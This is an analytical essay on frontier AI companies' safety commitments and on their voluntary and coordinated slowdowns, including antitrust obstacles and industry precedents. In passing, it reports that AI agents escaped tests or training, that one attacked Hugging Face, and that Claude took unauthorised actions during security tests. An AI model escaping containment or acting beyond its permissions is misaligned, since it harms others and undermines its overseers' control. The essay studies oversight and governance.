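| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic does not lead the race, or does not think the risk of catastrophe significant | It aims to at least match its competitors' safety efforts |

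These clauses follow from the argument in *Racing to the Precipice* that one team's caution protects the world only if that team wins. If a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI's filters on a similar model prevent less harm.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is valuable because it prevents a downward spiral. Suppose one company's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and its rival's rate 5. The first company can go down to 6 but not to 5. The rival can't use the same clause to go below 5, because its safeguards are already weaker. Google DeepMind's wording has no such requirement, so each company could justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to the other. Even under OpenAI's requirement, two companies could both lower their safeguards if each believed its own were better.

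### Did Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone?

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Nine months later it rewrote the policy, a change TIME reported as the end of the company's central safety pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

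That report is broadly right, though the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Since at least October 2024, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival developed dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made that exception the normal case. In an appendix on commitments related to competitors, the company says it will delay development if it leads the race and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

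Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped its policy would inspire. It doubted that any single company could meet the highest security standards, which might require help from national security agencies. It also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

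Only the last of these is about competition. If Anthropic could not meet its own standards even with unlimited time, promising to wait until it met them would have meant promising to stop altogether. That is a fair reason to rewrite a policy, but a company would also find its standards impossible to meet if the technology were too dangerous to build yet.

Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

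The new condition makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's restraint delays the danger. It also means that Anthropic has promised nothing for the situation it says it fears most, in which a less careful company is ahead.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic publicly changed its promise rather than breaking it, but the difference is small to a rival deciding whether to trust the company. Anthropic lists five versions of the policy issued between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In an assurance game, a company needs confidence that its rival will still be holding back next month, and a policy that changes this often gives it very little confidence.

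A framework can be useful even if it isn't strictly binding, because lawmakers can more easily require a safeguard that several companies already use, and a published goal lets outsiders check progress. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early.

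### What companies have actually held back

These are the main cases in which a leading company delayed, halted or restricted something by its own choice:

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | The full version of GPT-2 | Nine months | Fear of misuse |
| Google, May 2021 | Public use of its LaMDA chatbot | Almost two years | Errors and its reputation |
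| Anthropic, spring 2022 | The first version of Claude | About a year | Safety research, and fear of speeding up a race |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | A model with downloadable weights | About three weeks | More safety tests |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General access to Mythos-class models | Nine weeks | The model's skill at hacking |
| OpenAI, July and September 2026 | Training of some of its most capable models | No fixed period | Agents that escaped from tests or training |
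| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training, and new product features | Until each team met security criteria | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Until safeguards improve | Inadequate misuse classifiers, monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next generation | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment |

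Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had shown LaMDA in 2021 but worried that it would produce false or offensive statements. Anthropic had trained Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research first. Both companies opened their chatbots to the public within four months of ChatGPT's launch. This is some of the best evidence that one company's release can end other companies' restraint, though either might have released its chatbot anyway. Their delay may also have been the most commercially damaging restraint on the list, because ChatGPT became the name most people associate with AI.

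### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws. Axios reported that some of these flaws had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave it to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

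Anthropic said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. On June 9 it launched for general use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious release was justified, because the model did seem better at exploiting security flaws. It adds that people apparently got around the model's guardrails soon after its public release. The nine weeks before that release therefore helped mainly by giving defenders a head start, and less by making the release safe.

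The restriction cost Anthropic sales, though probably fewer than it would have cost a company whose rival was about to release a similar model. It also drew a lot of attention to how powerful the model was, and Anthropic could keep using the model for its own research.

### The halts after the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI stopped training the model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic halted some of its own training after Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests run without the usual safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned its pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous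 work.

Anthropic made sacrifices in taking these steps, although it chose the criteria itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading companies instead of one-off decisions, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

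OpenAI still moved to a stronger model after its halt. On August 28, less than six weeks after disclosing the attack, it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time of the announcement. Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists about the training while briefing them on a mathematical breakthrough.

OpenAI broke no promise by starting the new run, because it had never said it would stop all training, and it had improved its monitoring in the meantime. But the run shows that halting one model is weak evidence that a company is slowing down overall. In September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped. This presumably affected the new model too, if it was still being trained.

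### What did Anthropic's November delays cost?

Unlike the summer halts, Anthropic's main measure of November 30, a delay in pretraining, was not a response to an incident. Amodei wrote that the company had also delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Delaying staff use of a model, unlike delaying its release, could slow work on its successor.

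Six weeks sounds like a serious delay, but it may put off dangerous capabilities by very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to compare the measures:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
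| 60- to 90-day wait, for every improvement in models | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so much of the progress goes ahead without the new model. The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect because it applies again with each advance. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the pretraining figure is slightly too low.

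A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause involved any sacrifice. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models, it might have planned to use those weeks and computers for post-training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, since several employees have criticised the company by name, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed what the computers are doing.

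The staff moves are harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely. Constantin reports that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. A hundred people are less than 2% of Anthropic's workforce by the LinkedIn count, but researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and a rival would gladly hire them.

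Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the valuation set by the listing, that is a gain of about $105 billion, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly cost in revenue. The rise may have had other causes, including a rumour of a breakthrough in code-breaking that had spread over the weekend. Even so, Anthropic can't easily blame shareholders for its decision not to delay longer.

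### A threshold crossed

Between the summer halts and the November delays, Anthropic reached one of its own policy's thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold when its models improve at twice a baseline rate, or when it expects them to. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had changed this threshold earlier in the year.

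Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the wording through three versions of the prospectus:

- **October 26.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **November 2.** It added that this had already occurred in the past. It also wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 10.** It declared that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

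In August, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. Zinner notes that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

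METR's main analysis put Anthropic's speed-up between 1.5 and 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Applying a rule that changes a company's obligations at exactly 2 therefore requires judgement, and the company making that judgement has an interest in the answer. Anthropic deserves credit for counting expected progress instead of waiting for proof. But outsiders can't check its forecasts, because Anthropic removed them from what METR could publish.

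Anthropic did not have to slow down after crossing the threshold. Under the policy, it plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, test alignment more systematically and report on its progress. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining. The wait addresses the same danger as the threshold, so the two may well be connected. But Amodei said the company delayed pretraining because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires a halt, but only once a model does research at a superhuman level or new generations arrive five times as fast as in 2024.

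### Models that may never be safe to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety.

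The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a journalist. But there are many sources, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei's essay confirmed part of the account six days later. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Some people inside and outside the companies suggest keeping the strongest models for internal use and selling only products built with their help. But the companies could still use those models to build even stronger ones, and outsiders would have a harder time seeing how capable AI had become. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could therefore appear to make an enormous sacrifice by no longer releasing frontier models while still racing to build them.

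### How outsiders grade the companies

Several groups have tried to score the companies more systematically. They measure different things:

| Scorecard | What it covers | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence that 16 companies kept voluntary commitments made to the White House from 2023 | OpenAI, 83% | Average of 53% |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | 35 indicators for eight companies, graded by independent experts | Anthropic and OpenAI, C+ | Google DeepMind C, the other five in the D range |
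| SaferAI, December 2025 | 12 safety frameworks, judged on 65 criteria | 35% | Lowest score of 8% |

Only the first, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, is directly about keeping promises. Wang and colleagues awarded points for what companies had disclosed, so a company could lose points for something it did but didn't disclose. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. But Anthropic has now delayed a training run for this work, which suggests that secrecy doesn't fully explain the low scores.

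The Future of Life Institute's experts gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, so a sceptic may distrust its choice of indicators, although it did not assign the grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared the companies' frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries. It found that a company adopting the best feature of every existing framework would score only about 52%.

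A company can behave well even if its framework scores badly, or the reverse. METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026 provided better evidence, because METR's staff could compare what the company published with what it knew. Even so, Anthropic's reputation with safety advocates has suffered. In the November article about the delay, Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

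### When do companies hold back?

The early cases of restraint lasted most of a year or longer, while the 2026 cases whose length is known have lasted weeks. Competition is the most likely explanation, but the comparison is slightly unfair because AI capability now seems to grow about twice as fast as it did then.

Up to the spring of 2026, every case on the list was a delayed or restricted release. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have both interrupted training as well, which interferes more directly with capability growth.

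Incidents prompted the first of those interruptions, but nothing had gone wrong when Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 or pretraining in November 2026. In several of the other cases, including GPT-2, LaMDA and Mythos, the company was probably ahead, which fits the theory that a leader risks least by waiting. Anthropic's latest delay is the most interesting exception, since Amodei himself describes the race as close and no rival had promised to match the delay.

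No company has announced a halt to training because a model crossed a threshold in its safety framework, though the frameworks were supposed to handle that situation. Companies have produced safeguards and reports under these frameworks, but the delays have come from accidents and executives' judgement. Rivals can't predict either, so they can't rely on them when deciding whether to slow down too.

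The record also depends on what companies choose to publicise. They announce delays that make them look responsible, but they may also have cancelled dangerous projects or ignored warnings without saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision.

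In his November essay, Amodei added a promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He made no exception for what rivals might do. He also named no test that would change the company's mind, so, as with OpenAI's charter, the company alone decides whether the promise applies, even though it would have to give something up to keep it.

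## Could rival companies agree to slow down together?

Amodei's promise to stop leaves Anthropic to judge when it applies. Rivals could instead settle the conditions beforehand and check on each other. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme of this kind:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
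3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developers study the dangerous ability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the institute's further conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and they would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides.

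Any agreement to slow down would need at least four things:

- a limit that people can measure
- a way to check that each company is keeping to it
- a cost for breaking it
- few serious competitors outside it

Whether a company gains by breaking an agreement depends on its chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose cheating is worth *G* to a company, its rivals catch it with probability *p*, and it then pays a penalty *F*. The company can expect to lose by cheating if *pF* > *G*. In the earlier example of two companies sharing a market worth 10, a company that puts its loss from a disaster at 20 gains 1 by racing while its rival holds back. If it has a one in two chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 2, a fifth of the whole market, to deter it. At one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is more than the company could pay. Rivals can also punish a cheat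 by racing again, but by then the cheat may be well ahead.

Competitors outside the agreement limit how long it can last. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down together, they could delay their progress by roughly the length of their lead before the best outsider caught up. The outsiders might include xAI, the Chinese developers and Meta, whose chief executive has rejected a coordinated slowdown.

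### What exactly would they limit?

The companies could limit training computation, the time between generations of models, or the release and use of models without proven safeguards.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a simple network, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector could check a company's reported figure against its chips and their electricity use.

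A fixed amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stayed at the computation limit for two years would end up with a model that would have taken eight times as much computation at the start. AI systems that do research would probably shorten that halving time. A company could also move work out of the final training run, for instance by using another model to write better training data. The limit would have to cover all of this work and fall over time.

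A minimum wait between generations is easier to check, since anyone can count the days. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to significantly more capable models, so its effect would depend heavily on how "significantly" is defined. If only improvements of 10% or more counted, a company could make six 9% improvements in a row, for a total gain of 68%, without ever having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that was subject to the full wait would prevent this. But a company could still make each generation a bigger jump, because the rule doesn't limit the size of an improvement.

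Requiring proven safeguards comes closest to the purpose of pacing, but it is hard to prove that safeguards work. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent does something catastrophic in fewer than one in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model must not be able to tell that they are tests. A company that wanted to cheat could pick easy tests, train its model on them or hire a lenient evaluator.

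Combining a fixed wait with a safeguards requirement looks better than any single limit. The wait would give evaluators time to work, and the requirement would stop a company from letting that time pass without putting safeguards in place. Either way, someone has to inspect the company, and rivals won't want to show each other how they train their models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes and finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include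 and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Anthropic began the arrangement with METR about a month later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. It says evaluators need to know how tests can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

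Press accounts differ on how freely METR can speak. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, while EconoTimes stresses that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, begun before the embedding, suggests how both accounts can be true. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence, but METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

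Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to withdraw if they were accountants auditing a client.

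The complaint about staff is fair, since there are only six evaluators among some 5,600 employees. The complaint about closeness is weaker than it was in September. METR has since said publicly that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July, which Anthropic had not concluded in its own report. Evaluators too close to the company would probably have kept quiet about that. But METR can only publish its findings, not order Anthropic to stop a training run.

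Banking, which Amodei gives as a precedent, differs on this point. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and the banks can't remove them. Regulators can also order a bank to change what it does. This doesn't always work. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had spotted serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

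Other companies have moved more slowly. OpenAI has also promised to let evaluators in, but METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face covered a single incident and did not involve continuing access. For an agreement between rivals, evaluators would have to work at every member company and be free to tell the other members whether that company had kept to the limit. Sharing this might be less of a problem than it sounds, because "The company waited 90 days" gives away no trade secrets. Companies could let evaluators report that much even if they redacted everything else.

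### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to restrict output.

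Competition authorities have a good reason to distrust agreements to slow down a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. In both cases the authorities were protecting technology that reduced harm, whereas AI companies would be slowing down a technology in order to reduce harm. But the AI companies would also save money on research and keep selling their existing models for longer, so a court might find it hard to tell whether their real purpose was safety or profit.

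Companies may not be able to defend such an agreement by citing public safety. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and action by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

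Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their pausing scheme. In a longer paper, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | Nobody has agreed to anything |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | High | It looks like a plain restriction of output |
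| Each company makes its own contract with the same auditor | Lower, but real | One company's failed test still halts another's work |
| A law requires the pause | None | The companies are obeying the law |

An agreement to slow down becomes legally riskier as it becomes more useful. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make rivals trust each other, but Felstead points out that they would also help a prosecutor prove a conspiracy. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract either, so the penalties could be worthless. Even the clause in OpenAI's charter about helping a careful rival might cause trouble. Felstead says OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but helping the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which would create an agreement.

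This partly settles the argument between Sacks and the companies over antitrust law. Sacks is right that they don't need an exemption to slow down separately, as Anthropic has done. But he also told them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and the law may forbid such an agreement. Amodei claims only that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, which is consistent with Felstead's findings.

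Rival AI companies already cooperate on safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though only ones that were already public. An article in Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may explain that restriction. If so, uncertainty about the law is discouraging even cooperation that would probably be legal.

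### Ways around the antitrust problem

Regulators could say more clearly what they will allow. For more than two decades, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew them in 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and argued that collaboration in AI can be good for competition. But that argument works best for projects that produce more or better products, and a pause would do the opposite.

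New guidelines may not offer much assurance. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, the agencies withdrew the old guidelines partly because they thought these risked creating "safe harbors" with no basis in the antitrust statutes. Agencies with that view would be unlikely to create a safe harbour for pausing. Guidelines also don't bind the states or private companies that sue.

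Direct government supervision would give companies stronger protection. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets officials bring competitors together in a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Supporters of an AI agreement would have to argue that pacing AI serves national defence, which has become easier since AI agents started breaking into other people's computers. It would also require an administration that wants a slowdown, and the current administration has not asked for one.

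Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. Since 1984 it has protected registered joint research ventures by guaranteeing that courts judge them under the rule of reason and by sparing them triple damages, and Felstead looks to frameworks like this as models. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies but wants a narrow one, with conditions that prevent them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could also order the companies to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The companies can lobby together for such a law because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government from antitrust suits.

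Apart from antitrust, one objection to private agreements is that they are undemocratic. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab, company or special interest group. Three or four companies acting together would probably still count as a special interest group. Still, people who think the danger is close may prefer a private agreement next month to a democratic one in three years.

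### The White House accord

The closest thing to a joint agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should set up:

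- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports

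The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. According to Mascellino, the accord adds that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations.

The published terms don't limit how fast capability may grow. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a joint limit. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that broke its commitments, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That description is generous, because an auditor who visits once a year and reports to the board would seem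 to satisfy the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Its supporters disagreed about what it had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for AI safety. Twelve days earlier, Karpf had asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He thinks technology companies do what makes them money unless regulation changes what the market rewards, which a moral promise does not do.

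The promise might have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would risk legal action. But a violation would be hard to prove, because the wording is so loose that almost any set of internal controls could count as "robust".

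The accord's best feature is its membership, since Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, signed it alongside executives who want one. If the regular meetings produced a detailed testing standard, the same companies could later add a limit to it. But they may also have signed because it required so little of them.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes paused research together without a law requiring it. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other involved genes from viruses, including some that cause cancer in animals. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

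In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. The full moratorium had lasted only about seven months and covered specific experiments, so most of molecular biology carried on. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued its own guidelines the next year. Scientists who ignored the moratorium would have risked their reputations, and those who later ignored the guidelines would also have risked their grants.

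Commercial rivalry soon tested the rules. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Berg doubted the meeting would be easy to repeat. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA Modification Secured* (2008), he pointed out that the scientists of the 1970s had mostly worked for public institutions, while many of their successors worked for companies.

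### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988, while it was still trying to regain the public trust it had lost after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. In its first decade, the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not publicly punish members who fell short.

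King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked by checking whether its members improved faster than companies that had never joined. They measured this with the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry.

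The companies that joined already polluted more than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Those with the worst records may have had the most to gain from looking responsible. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The study was not an experiment, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, but its results do not support the idea that a public commitment improves behaviour by itself.

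But a later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that the same programme reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies that promise to police themselves might get much better at preventing failures that embarrass them or lose them customers, while neglecting risks to everyone else.

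### The nuclear operators' institute

The most encouraging precedent comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them had joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the sociologist Joseph Rees, describes how it worked.

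INPO sends teams, including engineers on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO shows them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a private meeting, where the worst performers have to face their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Emergency shutdowns, a rough measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to one or two in the early 1990s. The drop can't all be credited to INPO, since the government tightened its own rules in the same period.

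Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO spent years warning the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment for the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's private criticism carried weight because companies also faced a regulator that could close their plants.

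His title refers to the other reason for INPO's success. Another serious accident anywhere could have ended the American industry, so each company had a stake in how the others ran their plants. They also had little to lose by helping each other, because most were regional monopolies that sold power at regulated prices and did not compete for customers.

### How does AI compare?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
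|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limit or standard | Yes | Partly | Yes | No joint one |
| Outside checks | Few | None | Regular inspections | Just beginning |
| Cost of breaking it | Reputation, later grants | Very little | Insurance, peers, regulator | Mainly bad publicity |
| Important outsiders | Few | Many | None in the US | Several |
| Rivalry for customers | Very little | Strong | Very little | Intense |

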